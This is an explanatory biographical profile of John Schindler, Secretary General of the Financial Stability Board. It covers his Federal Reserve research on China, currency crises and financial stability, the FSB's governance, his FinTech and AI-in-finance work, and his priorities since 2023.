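# John Schindler: career at the Federal Reserve and work as Secretary General of the Financial Stability Board

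## Who is John Schindler, and what post does he hold?

John W. Schindler is an American economist and the Secretary General of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body in Basel, Switzerland, that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. He took up the post in February 2023, after more than twenty years at the Federal Reserve Board, the Washington body that governs the US central bank. According to his official FSB biography, *John Schindler*, he has a bachelor's degree in economics and mathematics from Washington and Lee University and a PhD in economics from the University of Pennsylvania, and he taught at Johns Hopkins University for more than 15 years. He is not John R. Schindler, the former intelligence analyst and columnist.

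As Secretary General, Schindler runs the FSB's staff. The members set policy, and he takes instructions from the Chair, who is usually a serving central bank governor.

### The Financial Stability Board

The G20, a group of large economies, created the FSB at its London summit in April 2009, during the global financial crisis. It did not start from nothing. A smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum, had existed since 1999 under a mandate from the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven. The G20 enlarged its membership, widened its mandate and renamed it. The stated aim, in the BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009), was to make it more effective as a place where authorities could deal with weak points in the financial system and agree on strong regulation. (The BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, an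 institution in Basel that serves central banks and houses the FSB.)

In a July 2026 speech, Schindler discussed why this needs an international body. The FSB published the speech with a note that the views were his own. He argued that participants in financial markets trade in risk and constantly look for the weakest link. If one country's rules are much lighter than its neighbours', risky business moves there, and the resulting trouble can spread back across the border. He accepted that a country that lets no capital in or out could argue that common rules matter little to it, and that a country with hardly any non-bank financial firms could say the same of the rules for those firms. But he thought most FSB members were too open and too closely connected for either argument to work.

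The FSB's members are institutions, and a country may have several. The United States has three: the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hong Kong and Singapore have one each. In its annual financial report, the FSB (2026) counted 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international organisations. Older FSB documents list 24 jurisdictions; the twenty-fifth is the European Union, which takes part through the European Central Bank and the European Commission. The international organisations include the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and bodies that write global standards for particular industries, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Russia's finance ministry and central bank are still members, but the Russian authorities have agreed not to attend meetings for now. Six regional groups include about 70 other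 jurisdictions, which can discuss the FSB's work but have no part in its decisions.

The Plenary, the assembly of members, makes those decisions by consensus, without votes. Under the FSB's Articles of Association (FSB, 2025), a decision is approved if members have had a proper opportunity to object and none has done so. Formally, then, an objection from Argentina's finance ministry can block a proposal just as one from the US Treasury can. Consensus also shifts when governments change, because finance ministries sit in the Plenary and bring their governments' priorities. Schindler acknowledged in the same speech that the shifts of recent years may have been larger or faster than before. He advised members to attend the two in-person meetings each year, send their most senior official, and bring a counter-proposal instead of a refusal.

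Agreements in the Plenary are not legally binding. The FSB is not based on a treaty, and the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) creates no legal rights or obligations. Under the FSB's Articles, members can also recuse themselves from any policy work that does not fit their own legal or policy framework. A bank in Frankfurt or a fund in New York therefore has to follow an FSB recommendation only once European, German or American authorities write it into their own rules.

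Members commit to implementing international financial standards, undergoing periodic peer reviews and taking part in monitoring of what each member has done. The FSB publishes reports and regularly updates the G20 on progress, so a member's delays may become public. The FSB also argues that its membership makes up for its lack of legal force, because the member authorities have the power to carry out what they agree. This is true of a regulator acting within its existing powers, but less so when a change needs new legislation, which no central bank, ministry or regulator can pass by itself.

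### Who decides and who carries out

The Charter, the Articles and the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* together divide the work as follows.

| Part of the FSB | Who it is | How they get there | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | 73 representatives, mostly central bank governors, heads of regulators and senior finance ministry officials | Member institutions send them | Adopts reports and recommendations, approves the budget and work programme, appoints the Chair and the Secretary General |
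| Chair | Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England | The Plenary appoints one of its own for three years, renewable once | Leads the Plenary, speaks for the FSB, oversees the Secretariat |
| Secretary General | John Schindler | The Plenary appoints on the Chair's proposal for five years, renewable | Directs the Secretariat and selects its staff, on the Chair's instructions |
| Secretariat | About 40 people in Basel | The Secretary General selects them | Supports the committees and working groups, helps members cooperate, handles communication and records |

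The Secretary General's formal powers are narrow. Schindler cannot adopt a recommendation, and the Chair is the FSB's principal spokesperson. Members, rather than Schindler, lead the committees that develop much of the policy before it reaches the Plenary. Tiff Macklem, Governor of the Bank of Canada, chairs the committee that looks for vulnerabilities in the financial system, and Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve Board chairs the one on supervision and regulation.

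The FSB has been an association under Swiss law since January 2013. Under its Articles, the Chair and the Secretary General form its Executive, the two people who may represent it in dealings with outsiders. Even together, they can commit the FSB legally only with the Plenary's approval. Schindler and Klaas Knot, Bailey's predecessor as Chair, signed the amended Articles that the Plenary adopted in Madrid on 11 June 2025.

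The FSB's vacancy notice (FSB, 2022) described a broader job than its rulebook does. The FSB wanted someone to work with the Chair and members on the organisation's strategy, to "help generate consensus on policy recommendations", and to represent it at G20 meetings. Most of that work is persuasion and preparation, and the Secretary General has some advantages in both. He works for the FSB full time, while the Chair normally has a central bank to run and receives no pay from the FSB. He can also stay on after a Chair leaves. Knot was Chair when Schindler arrived, and Bailey had taken over by August 2025, when he and Schindler signed the accounts that the FSB (2025) published that month.

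Under the FSB Charter, the Secretary General owes his duty solely to the FSB, so Schindler does not represent the United States. The FSB's three American members represent themselves.

The organisation he directs is small. The Secretariat had 32 people on 31 March 2023, weeks after he started (FSB, 2023), and 37.6 three years later, counting part-time posts as fractions. The BIS contributed 14.9 million of the 15.2 million Swiss francs in running costs for the year to March 2026, and also provided free office space and administrative support. Most of the staff come from member authorities, often for a limited period, as Schindler himself did in 2015 and 2016. Martin Moloney has been his deputy since September 2024. The FSB recruited Moloney from the top staff job at the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for securities regulators.

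### The appointment in 2022 and the start in 2023

The FSB appointed Schindler Secretary General in November 2022, while he was still at the Federal Reserve Board, and he began work in February 2023. Accounts of his career often confuse the two dates.

Schindler is the FSB's third Secretary General. The first, Svein Andresen, had led the staff of the FSB and its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, for nearly two decades when the FSB (2017) named Dietrich Domanski to succeed him. Domanski, a BIS economist who had earlier worked at Germany's Bundesbank, took office on 15 January 2018, according to the FSB's *Archives*. Like Schindler, he had a renewable five-year contract.

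The FSB began looking for Domanski's successor near the end of his five years in the post. Its vacancy notice is dated 31 May 2022, though the FSB later gave June as the start of recruitment in a press release. Domanski was to leave towards the end of the year, and candidates had until 8 July to apply. The FSB asked for deep experience of national and international policymaking, and expected applicants to hold a senior and visible position in a central bank, treasury, supervisory authority or international body. Schindler was then a Senior Associate Director in the Federal Reserve Board's Division of Financial Stability and had worked in the Secretariat.

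Knot, who was both FSB Chair and President of the Dutch central bank, chaired the Nominations Committee that ran the recruitment in 2022. The new Secretary General would therefore report to the person who had led the search for him. Five years earlier, Jens Weidmann of the Bundesbank had led the committee that found Domanski, while Mark Carney was FSB Chair. The 2022 arrangement fits the Charter, under which the Chair proposes a candidate and the Plenary makes the appointment.

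The FSB (2022) announced the choice of Schindler on 14 November 2022. In its press release, it said he had worked on a broad range of financial stability issues and had been closely involved with the FSB "over the past couple of years", but it gave no starting date. Domanski was still in office and gave a speech as Secretary General the next day, which the FSB's *Archives* list under his name. According to the FSB's biography of Schindler, he joined in February 2023, though it doesn't give the exact day. The handover came a little later than the vacancy notice had suggested, and roughly five years after Domanski had started.

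Schindler explained why he applied in *W&L Alumnus Appointed Secretary General of the Financial Stability Board*, a profile from his old university, Washington and Lee. He had thought the post would "someday" be a great opportunity, and was surprised to learn in June 2022 that it was about to fall vacant. He decided it was "worth pursuing", though he loved the Federal Reserve Board and found it difficult to leave. The FSB's global reach attracted him, since the stability of the financial system affects everyone. An alumni profile of a new appointee is unlikely to include doubts or other motives, but the remark about "someday" suggests that he had the post in mind before it came open.

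Schindler's five-year term ends in February 2028 if it runs from when he started, in February 2023. The Charter sets the length of the term but not its starting point, and counting from the announcement of his appointment would give November 2027. Domanski's tenure suggests the later date is right. The FSB announced his appointment on 6 October 2017 and he started in January 2018, and he was still speaking as Secretary General in mid-November 2022, more than five years after the announcement.

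The notices collected in the FSB's *Governance* include no announcement of a renewal or a new search as of mid-November 2026. The FSB opened its last two searches in July 2017 and at the end of May 2022, each six to nine months before the new Secretary General started. On that pattern, a search for a 2028 start would begin around the middle of 2027, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about the FSB's plans. Schindler was still in the post at the end of November 2026, when Wood (2026) interviewed him in *Q&A* for the trade publication Risk.net.

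## What did he do at the Federal Reserve?

Schindler joined the Federal Reserve Board in 2000, the year he finished his doctorate at Pennsylvania. He had graduated from Washington and Lee in 1994. At the Board he worked first on international trade and currencies, and by early 2012 he was working on financial stability. He stayed on the staff until he moved to Basel.

His first Fed paper, in 2001, tested models of how people search for jobs. After that he wrote mostly about China. He worked in the Division of International Finance, and by October 2006 he was a senior economist in its Trade and Quantitative Studies Section, according to an archived Federal Reserve Board staff page, *John W. Schindler*.

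During the global financial crisis, the Fed lent him to the US Treasury, where he was Chief International Economist in 2008 and 2009. He remained a Fed employee, and a Federal Reserve Board staff page from March 2012 shows unbroken service since 2000. The same page lists two visiting posts in Santiago in 2009, as a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile and as a scholar at the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. He had begun teaching part-time at Johns Hopkins in 2005.

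His later promotions are harder to date. He was in the Fed's Office of Financial Stability by 1 March 2012, according to the title slide of his talk *Financial Stability* (Schindler, 2012). An undated World Economic Forum profile lists him as an assistant director there. By December 2020 a Division of Financial Stability was doing the office's work, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Meet the Economists* lists him among the division's staff without a title. The earliest dated evidence that he was a senior associate director is the FSB announcement of November 2022. That rank is close to the top of the division, which had one director and two senior associate directors in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Board.

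In the table, "by" marks the earliest dated evidence of a post, which he may have held for some time already.

| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Joins the Federal Reserve Board |
| By January 2004 | Economist, Division of International Finance |
| By October 2006 | Senior economist, Trade and Quantitative Studies Section |
| 2008–2009 | Chief International Economist, US Treasury (secondment) |
| 2009 | Visiting posts in Chile and at the UN commission |
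| By March 2012 | Office of Financial Stability |
| Undated, probably before December 2020 | Assistant director, Office of Financial Stability Policy and Research |
| 2015–2016 | FSB Secretariat (secondment) |
| By December 2020 | Division of Financial Stability, title unknown |
| By November 2022 | Senior associate director, Division of Financial Stability |

### Was China exporting deflation?

Five of the seven publications on his 2012 staff page are about China's trade. One addressed a popular worry of the early 2000s, that cheap Chinese goods were pulling down prices everywhere. Many observers believed this because China's exports were booming, its consumer prices had been flat or falling for several years, and it fixed its currency to the dollar.

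In the Fed discussion paper *Is China "Exporting Deflation"?*, Kamin, Marazzi and Schindler (2004) set out to measure the effect of China's exports on prices in other countries. They knew of no earlier research that had done so for a whole country's prices rather than a single industry's. There were reasons to doubt that the effect was large, since China produced only about 5 percent of the world's output and its imports were growing as well as its exports.

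They began with a simple model of a world with two economies, China and everyone else. Each makes one good, and the amount of money in each is fixed, so total spending cannot change. If China becomes more productive, the same spending has to buy more goods, and the average price falls:

change in world consumer prices = −δ × η × growth in Chinese productivity

Here δ is the share of world spending that goes to Chinese goods, and η measures how strongly Chinese output responds to productivity. With δ at 0.05, η at 1 and productivity growing by 6 percent a year, world inflation is 0.3 percentage points lower each year. In the model, central banks do not respond. In practice they could offset the lower inflation with looser monetary policy, though they would need time to notice it and the policy would take more time to work.

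The next step was to look at American data. The US government did not publish import prices by country of origin, so nobody could read the price of Chinese goods directly. It did publish prices by type of product, and China's share of imports of each type. Kamin and colleagues therefore asked whether prices fell most where China's share rose most. They had usable data for 74 product groups from 1993 to 2002, which covered over three quarters of US goods imports by value. Their main regression had this form:

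import inflation = β₀ + β₁ × change in China's share + β₂ × China's initial share + β₃ × earlier import inflation

The last term, earlier inflation in the same industry, was a rough control for competition. Fierce competition could both push prices down and drive manufacturers to China, so prices could fall as Chinese exports rose without the exports being the cause. At first the control seemed to have no effect, but that result depended heavily on coffee, which the US hardly buys from China. Coffee prices had risen by 21 percent between 1993 and 1997 and then fallen by 22 percent by 2002. When the economists left coffee out, the control worked as they had expected.

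In that version, each one-percentage-point rise in China's share was associated with import inflation that was 0.79 points lower, or about 1.3 points lower in the long run. China's share of all US imports was growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the implied effect on import prices was about 0.8 points a year. The economists put the effect on consumer prices at only 0.1 points a year or less, because imported goods made up less than a tenth of what American shoppers bought.

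They expected to find that Chinese competition had also forced American manufacturers to cut prices. But across 388 industries they found no significant link between China's import share and US producer prices. They suggested that Chinese and American goods might not be close substitutes, or that China's share of most US markets was still too small to matter. China might also have been taking sales mainly from other Asian exporters, partly because those countries were sending parts to China for assembly.

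For other countries, they used trade records from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and compared 1993 with 2001. The records gave the value and quantity of imports in roughly 2,500 categories, which they used to calculate an average price per unit. Across 26 countries, Chinese goods lowered import inflation by a median of 0.1 percentage points a year and an average of 0.25. The effect was about 1 percentage point in Japan, Korea and the United States.

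The US estimates do not agree very well. When the economists reran their regression on the OECD data, they found an effect on US import prices of 0.1 points a year, compared with 0.8 using the official price data. They called this "the same general ballpark", although one figure is eight times the other. The gap does little harm to their conclusion about consumer prices, since the lower figure makes the effect on shoppers even smaller, but it leaves the size of the effect on import prices quite uncertain.

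Prices per unit also do not account for quality, and later work on Japan suggests that this matters. In *Exporting Deflation?*, Broda and Weinstein (2010) found that Chinese goods were much cheaper than other exporters' goods but followed the same price trend. But they estimated that the typical Chinese exporter's price for a given level of quality halved between 1992 and 2005, so Japanese buyers were getting better products for their money.

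The journal version, *The Impact of Chinese Exports on Global Import Prices* (Kamin, Marazzi and Schindler, 2006), reported the same modest effects. Schindler's staff pages list it under the old title, so it is easy to mistake for a separate paper.

### What pushes a currency into crisis

A currency can collapse because a country has run its economy badly or because something goes wrong abroad. In *The Contribution of Domestic and External Factors to Emerging Market Devaluation Crises*, Kamin, Schindler and Samuel (2001) tried to separate these causes for 26 emerging-market countries. The data appear to run from 1981 to 1999, judging by a library catalogue entry for the version that Kamin and colleagues published in 2007.

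They used probit models, a standard way to estimate the probability of an event that either happens or does not. In outline:

probability of a crisis = Φ(a + b × domestic factors + c × external factors)

The function Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Past crises determine the weights a, b and c. Because domestic and external factors enter separately, an economist can remove one set and see how far the probability drops. *The Contributions of Domestic and External Factors to Latin American Devaluation Crises* (Kamin and Babson, 1999) had already done this for six Latin American countries. Schindler joined the project when it grew to 26 countries.

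On average, most of the estimated risk came from domestic conditions, and external shocks and imbalances added little. But external factors explained much more of the jump in risk in the years when crises struck. In an invented example, a country's risk is 10 percent in a normal year and 40 percent in the year its currency collapses. External factors would account for little of the 10 percent but a much larger share of the extra 30 points.

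The three economists concluded that the cost of giving up a flexible exchange rate, either by adopting the dollar or through a currency board, which ties the local currency rigidly to a foreign one, "may be quite high for some countries". If shocks from abroad tip countries into crisis, a country that cannot let its currency fall has lost one way of absorbing them. The conclusion also depends on a flexible rate actually softening these shocks, which the probabilities alone don't establish. Kamin, Schindler and Samuel reached the same conclusion six years later in a journal article, *The contribution of domestic and external factors to emerging market currency crises* (2007).

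### Watching for threats to the financial system

After the global financial crisis, Congress set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators chaired by the Treasury, and the Fed created its own Office of Financial Stability. Speaking in a personal capacity in his 2012 talk, Schindler said the office's two jobs were to spot and monitor threats to the financial system and to develop and compare policies that might reduce them.

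He divided the risks into structural and cyclical. Structural risks come from how the system is built and exist in good times and bad. For example, the failure of a large bank with many connections can bring down others. Schindler's remedies included making such failures less likely and less costly, stepping in early when a firm weakens, and requiring plans for how it would recover or close. He also wanted reform of "shadow banking", now more often called nonbank financial intermediation. For derivatives that firms trade privately with each other, he favoured standard contracts and central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between buyer and seller.

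Cyclical risks build up during booms. To spot them, the staff watch for heavy borrowing, rising asset prices, untested products, and firms that fund long-term investments with short-term loans. Schindler listed tools that regulators could tighten in a boom and relax afterwards. They could make banks hold more capital against the same loans, raise the deposit that investors must put down when they trade with borrowed money, or limit mortgages relative to the value of the house. He also included monetary policy. He presented all of these as tools whose effectiveness still needed evaluating, and did not argue for any one of them.

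He said three dangers remained: Europe, the weak US housing market, and too much reliance on short-term funding from large investors, who can withdraw it quickly. He also wanted more attention to tail risks, meaning rare but very damaging events. His research topics at the time included tail risks and indexes that combine many market indicators into a single measure of financial conditions.

The Federal Reserve Board describes the division's current work in much the same way, but adds longer-term research. The staff monitor, analyse and make recommendations to the Board's governors, who make the decisions. According to the FSB, Schindler helped set the division's direction as a senior associate director.

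### The climate committee

Schindler was also the first chair of the Fed's Financial Stability Climate Committee. The Fed was setting up the committee in March 2021, so he led it sometime between then and his departure for Basel.

That month, Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, explained the new committee's purpose in *Financial Stability Implications of Climate Change* (Brainard, 2021). The Fed already had a committee to look at what climate change could do to individual banks. She said the new one would look at the system as a whole, because what protects one firm may only move the risk to another. For instance, an insurer can make itself safer by passing its flood risk to a reinsurer, but the risk stays somewhere in the system.

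Brainard gave housing as an example of how trouble might spread. Insurers had already begun to leave some areas of California and Florida with a high risk of fire or flood. Homes there may lose value, which makes their mortgages and the securities that contain those mortgages riskier. If investors have underestimated the danger and all realise it at once, prices could fall suddenly. She wanted the Fed to study such chains of events with scenario analysis, which works through the consequences of assumed events instead of forecasting the most likely one. She also gave the committee the goals of coordinating with other US regulators and increasing the Fed's influence abroad on the issue.

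In *Climate Change and Financial Stability*, another governor, Christopher Waller (2023), accepted that climate change is real but denied that it seriously threatened large banks or US financial stability. He thought that singling it out would draw attention away from other risks. In *Federal Reserve official says climate change isn’t a serious financial risk*, Matthews and Roston (2023) reported his argument that fires and hurricanes could devastate a community without mattering much to the national economy. He thought property values might fall in particular cities but saw no evidence of a wider danger. That October, in *Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions*, Waller (2023) refused for the same reasons to support new climate guidance for big banks.

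The disagreement is largely about whether local losses stay local. Brainard described several ways they might spread, but she didn't estimate how large the effects would be and said the most extreme cases were very hard to quantify. Waller could fairly point to the missing evidence. But if the climate is changing, as both accepted, the modest losses so far are a poor guide to future ones. That is a decent argument for studying the question, which was the committee's job, but a weaker one for special rules.

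The Fed has since moved towards Waller's position. It ran a pilot scenario exercise and published a summary in May 2024. But on 17 January 2025 it announced that it had left the Network of Central Banks and Supervisors for Greening the Financial System, an international group it had joined in December 2020, because the group's work had gone beyond the Fed's mandate. By leaving, the Fed also lost a forum where it could have had the influence Brainard wanted. In October 2025 the Fed and the other federal banking regulators withdrew the guidance that Waller had opposed.

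## What did he do on financial technology and with the FSB before he led it?

The Fed lent Schindler to the FSB Secretariat in 2015 and 2016. The FSB mentioned the secondment when it announced his appointment as Secretary General, but neither the announcement nor his FSB biography describes his tasks. He may have worked on FinTech, the use of new technology to change financial services. The FSB produced an internal paper with a framework for analysing FinTech's effects in March 2016, and Schindler had drafted his own paper by that September. But the FSB named no author when it later cited the internal paper, so his part in it, if any, is unknown.

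### Chairing the Financial Innovation Network

His role is clearer from 2017. By then he was back at the Fed as an associate director and chaired the FSB's Financial Innovation Network, a group of central bank and regulatory officials who followed new financial products and technologies. Three reports from that year list him as its chair. Dozens of officials worked on them, and the membership lists do not show who wrote which part, so the findings should be credited to the groups rather than to Schindler personally.

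In May, the BIS (2017) published a report on FinTech credit, meaning loans that online platforms arrange. It came from a joint working group of the FSB and a committee of central banks, and Schindler is listed first among its members. The group found no internationally agreed rules for this kind of lending. Of the 23 jurisdictions it compared, only China, France, Indonesia, Spain and the United Kingdom had rules specifically for it. China let an individual borrow no more than 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, through any one platform. Other countries applied their existing laws. In Germany, a platform needed a banking licence or a licensed bank as a partner.

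The Financial Stability Board published *Financial Stability Implications from FinTech* (2017) in June. Its Plenary had agreed the previous November to set up a group for this work, according to *FSB issues a report on the financial stability implications from FinTech* (Mondo Visione, 2017). Carolyn Wilkins of the Bank of Canada chaired the group, and Schindler sat on it as head of the network. The group saw no compelling risks to financial stability yet, but most FinTech businesses were still small and data were scarce. It wanted authorities to cooperate first on cyberattacks, on financial firms' reliance on the same technology suppliers, and on risks that could grow with the market, such as unstable funding for lending platforms.

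The network drafted the Financial Stability Board's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services*, published in November 2017. Schindler comes first in the list of 23 drafters. Because hardly any data existed on how financial firms used AI, the drafters held workshops in San Francisco and Basel with financial institutions, AI companies and large technology firms. The FSB returned to the subject in 2024.

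The paper defined AI as computer systems that can do tasks that traditionally required human intelligence. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program improves through experience, with little or no human help. The paper stressed that machine learning finds correlations and cannot determine causes. This was more cautious than the June report, in which the FSB had suggested that AI tools could help firms and supervisors understand causal relationships.

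They expected benefits such as cheaper credit assessment, better fraud detection and more effective supervision. They also described several ways in which AI could threaten the wider system:

- Financial firms might come to depend on a few technology companies outside the reach of financial regulators. If one of those companies failed, it could disrupt many firms at once.
- If several firms traded on models they did not understand, neither they nor their supervisors could predict how the trades would interact.
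- Many models had learned from data gathered in calm markets, so they might recommend the wrong actions in a crisis.

The drafters called all of this preliminary.

It is not clear how long Schindler kept the chair. An undated biography on the website of the Point Zero Forum conference lists David Mills, another Fed official, as a co-chair of the network. The FSB said in 2022 that Schindler had recently been closely involved in its work, but it did not name any group.

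### Why did FinTech take off when it did?

Schindler set out his own ideas in *FinTech and Financial Innovation* (Schindler, 2017), which the Federal Reserve Board published in August 2017. He asked why so many fintech innovations had appeared at once, and why they attracted so much more attention than earlier financial innovations. The paper grew out of a speech for a seminar at Brazil's central bank, and he had written a preliminary draft with the same abstract (Schindler, 2016) by September 2016.

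He adapted his definition from the FSB. FinTech, in the draft, is financial innovation that technology makes possible, that could lead to new business models, applications, processes, products or services, and that has a material effect on financial markets, institutions and services. The definition that the FSB published in 2017 differs only in leaving services out of the list of possible results. Schindler gave five examples:

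- online marketplace lending, or peer-to-peer lending, in which investors lend to borrowers through a website
- equity crowdfunding, in which members of the public buy stakes in small companies online
- robo-advice, which is automated financial advice
- financial uses of distributed ledgers, which are transaction records that many computers keep jointly, like the one behind Bitcoin
- financial uses of machine learning

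He liked the requirement of a material effect because it excluded minor uses of technology. He admitted that it also covered high-frequency trading, which most people do not call FinTech.

To explain the timing, he used a supply and demand framework from an unpublished manuscript that he and K. Kimbrough had written in 2014. On the supply side, the obvious driver is technology. A 1966 British patent made it possible to store a PIN on a card, and the first cash machine opened in London less than a year later. One innovation can also make another possible. Credit default swaps, which are contracts that protect an investor if a borrower defaults, had to trade widely before anyone could sell an index of them. Economic conditions matter too. The US housing crash left banks and other financial institutions owning a lot of property, and some turned the rental income into securities.

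His other supply driver was regulation, and his example was collateralised commercial paper. After the financial crisis, supervisors wanted banks to rely less on short-term borrowing, while other reforms made money market funds less willing to lend to them for longer periods. Banks responded with an arrangement in which a separate company sells short-term debt to the funds and puts the money into the secured loan that the bank wanted. The funds then hold an asset that counts as liquid under their rules.

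On the demand side, he again named regulation, along with demographics. Banks must hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash they expect to lose over the next 30 days, including any debt that falls due in that time. This made callable commercial paper attractive, because it is short-term debt that a bank can repay before it comes within 30 days of maturity. For demographics, he cited a Federal Reserve survey in which 67 percent of people under 30 had used mobile banking in the past year, compared with 18 percent of those over 60.

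Schindler argued that several of these drivers had coincided after the crisis. Banks had cut back their lending to small businesses and riskier consumers, which created an opportunity for peer-to-peer lenders. Low interest rates reduced profits, so technology that cut costs became more attractive. Smartphones had spread, and younger customers wanted financial services on them.

His explanation of the timing is sensible but loose. He did not estimate how much each driver contributed, or check whether similar combinations had produced similar bursts of innovation in the past. The supply and demand drivers also overlap. He noted that the 30-day rule both made banks want callable commercial paper and led someone to supply it.

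### How deep does an innovation go?

Schindler's explanation for the attention was that many FinTech innovations are unusually deep. He distinguished three depths.

| Depth | What changes | Traditional examples | FinTech examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A feature of an existing product | Callable commercial paper | Online banking |
| Genuine | The product itself | The first bonds, shares and life insurance; credit default swaps | Peer-to-peer lending, equity crowdfunding, Bitcoin |
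| Foundational | The structure on which products rest | Banks, double-entry bookkeeping, the corporation | Distributed ledgers |

He included machine learning in his examples of FinTech but never gave it a depth.

Callable commercial paper differs little from ordinary commercial paper. The same banks issue it for much the same purposes, and its risks are only slightly different. Adding another feature, such as a right for the buyer to demand early repayment, might not make it more desirable and could even shrink its market. Credit default swaps were a bigger change because they were the first product that let investors price the risk of a company defaulting and protect themselves against it, whereas earlier swaps let two parties exchange streams of income. The creation of banks was a bigger change still, because it made possible savings accounts, home mortgages and bank notes, to which people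 could then add new features.

He thinks depth matters because people can build more on a deep innovation than on a shallow one. In the published abstract, he added that a greater potential to transform finance "can also lead to a greater chance of affecting financial stability".

The first step is persuasive, but the second needs more support. An innovation's danger also depends on how large its market becomes, how much borrowing it involves and how closely it ties firms together. Schindler classed much of FinTech as deep, yet the FSB group he sat on saw no compelling risks from it in 2017, when most of it was small. Shallow innovations can also do harm. He counted a new way of structuring a securitisation, a pool of loans turned into tradable securities, as a surface innovation, but complicated repackagings of mortgage securities were at the centre of the 2008 crisis. He could reply, correctly,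 that they were only possible because securitisation itself had been a genuine innovation, but then depth gives a regulator little help in deciding which of the later products to worry about.

The levels are also hard to apply. Schindler accepted that they are a continuum, and he wondered whether credit default swaps, one of his main examples of a genuine innovation, were just modified swaps. His classification also changed. In *FinTech* (Schindler, 2017), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago on 29 March 2017, he compared finance to a building with a foundation, a superstructure and features. He put smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically, in the superstructure, although in the draft he had described them as a foundation for other products. He included a slide on machine learning in the talk but did not assign it to any part of the building.

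He offered no measure for deciding such cases. One could count the products that people later build on an innovation, but regulators need to judge a technology before those products exist. His argument is also somewhat circular. His definition of FinTech already requires a material effect on finance, so innovations that meet it are bound to look more important than the average new financial product.

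### What were regulators doing about it?

In the rest of the Chicago talk, where he spoke for himself and not for the Fed, Schindler presented the results of an FSB survey. Institutions in more than 20 countries had changed their rules because of FinTech or were planning to. Some wanted to help innovators, for example with regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test new products under controlled conditions. Others were clarifying how the law applied. Australia had issued guidance on peer-to-peer lending and robo-advice, and France had set up a framework for crowdfunding. Some had introduced new restrictions, including China on peer-to-peer lending and the US Securities and Exchange Commission on crowdfunding.

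A few authorities were experimenting with the technology themselves. Sweden was studying an electronic version of its currency, the krona, and the United States was working on faster payments. Schindler said all the US authorities were working on FinTech in some way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had proposed a special charter for FinTech companies, and the Fed had made FinTech a high priority.

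The Financial Stability Board published fuller results in its June report. Of 26 jurisdictions, 20 had already acted, five planned to, and one, Saudi Arabia, had found it needed no changes. In Chicago, Schindler had mentioned several smaller countries that thought they had too little FinTech to justify action. Both accounts may be right, because a country could change its rules in one area and decide against it in another.

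He listed financial stability last among regulators' motives, after consumer protection, wider access to finance and market integrity. This order is consistent with the June figures, in which 17 of the 20 jurisdictions that gave their aims named consumer protection and only eight jurisdictions mentioned financial stability. In another talk on the survey at the International Monetary Fund in December 2017, *Regulatory Approaches to FinTech* (Schindler, 2017), he left financial stability off the list.

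The FSB thought this partly reflected how new and small most of these markets were. But regulators also had few official figures on the markets' size. Many FinTech firms were outside their authority or had little duty to report, so regulators often relied on estimates from academics, consultants and the industry itself.

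## What has his job covered since 2023, and where does AI come in?

On 28 July 2026 Schindler listed the FSB's priorities in a speech at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which published it as *Financial Stability Board’s John Schindler on the prognosis for multilateralism* (Schindler, 2026). Nonbank finance came first, followed by digital innovation, which includes crypto-assets, stablecoins and AI. (Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers try to hold them at a fixed value, usually one dollar.) The rest were cross-border payments, the assessment of vulnerabilities, the monitoring of past reforms, and supervisory and regulatory practices. He left climate change off the list without explaining why, although he once chaired the Fed's committee on it.

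The payments work dates from 2020, when the G20 asked the FSB for a roadmap to improve payments between countries. Schindler said 29 jurisdictions had volunteered to write their own action plans. The FSB said in a November press release, *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), that progress would depend on action by national authorities, their coordination with private firms, and support from international organisations.

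Monitoring has become more important under Andrew Bailey. Bailey (2025) said in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that the FSB would shift its focus from writing policy to helping members carry out what they had already agreed. An interim review led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB Chair, had found that members had not fully or consistently put the G20's reforms into effect, according to an FSB press release that month. Basel III, the set of bank capital and liquidity standards that followed the 2008 crisis, was still incomplete.

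Schindler's job also still covers banks. In October 2026 the FSB reviewed whether its members can provide temporary public funding to a failed bank while the authorities wind it down or restructure it. China and the European Union were among those that fell short, according to Wood, who interviewed Schindler on the subject in November. In an earlier Risk.net interview, *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals*, Schindler warned against creating banks too large to fail safely. He thought authorities might in future stop very large banks such as JP Morgan and UBS from bidding for failed lenders.

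### Why nonbanks worry him

Nonbank finance has been his main theme from the start. His 2023 speech at Oxford's Saïd Business School was subtitled "Why the FSB is focused on non-bank financial intermediation", according to the FSB. The same year he defended the extra attention to nonbanks in an interview for Euromoney's *Basel endgame heightens shadow-banking fears*. Silicon Valley Bank had just collapsed, and the magazine asked whether regulators risked neglecting banks.

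In *Building bridges*, a speech in Budapest in September 2024, Schindler gave three reasons for the nonbank sector's growth: stricter rules for banks had moved some business elsewhere, years of low interest rates had sent investors looking for higher returns, and technology had created new kinds of lender. He put nonbank assets at about $220 trillion in 2022. At New York University in January 2026, he gave a figure of $260 trillion for 2024, just over half of the world's financial assets. Rising asset prices can increase these totals without anyone taking a new kind of risk, and Schindler said in Budapest that no single number could show where risk was building up.

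As evidence, he cited a series of recent crises in which nonbanks had made a shock worse. He described them in most detail in a New York speech, which the Financial Stability Board published as *Sense and Sensibility in nonbank regulation* (2026).

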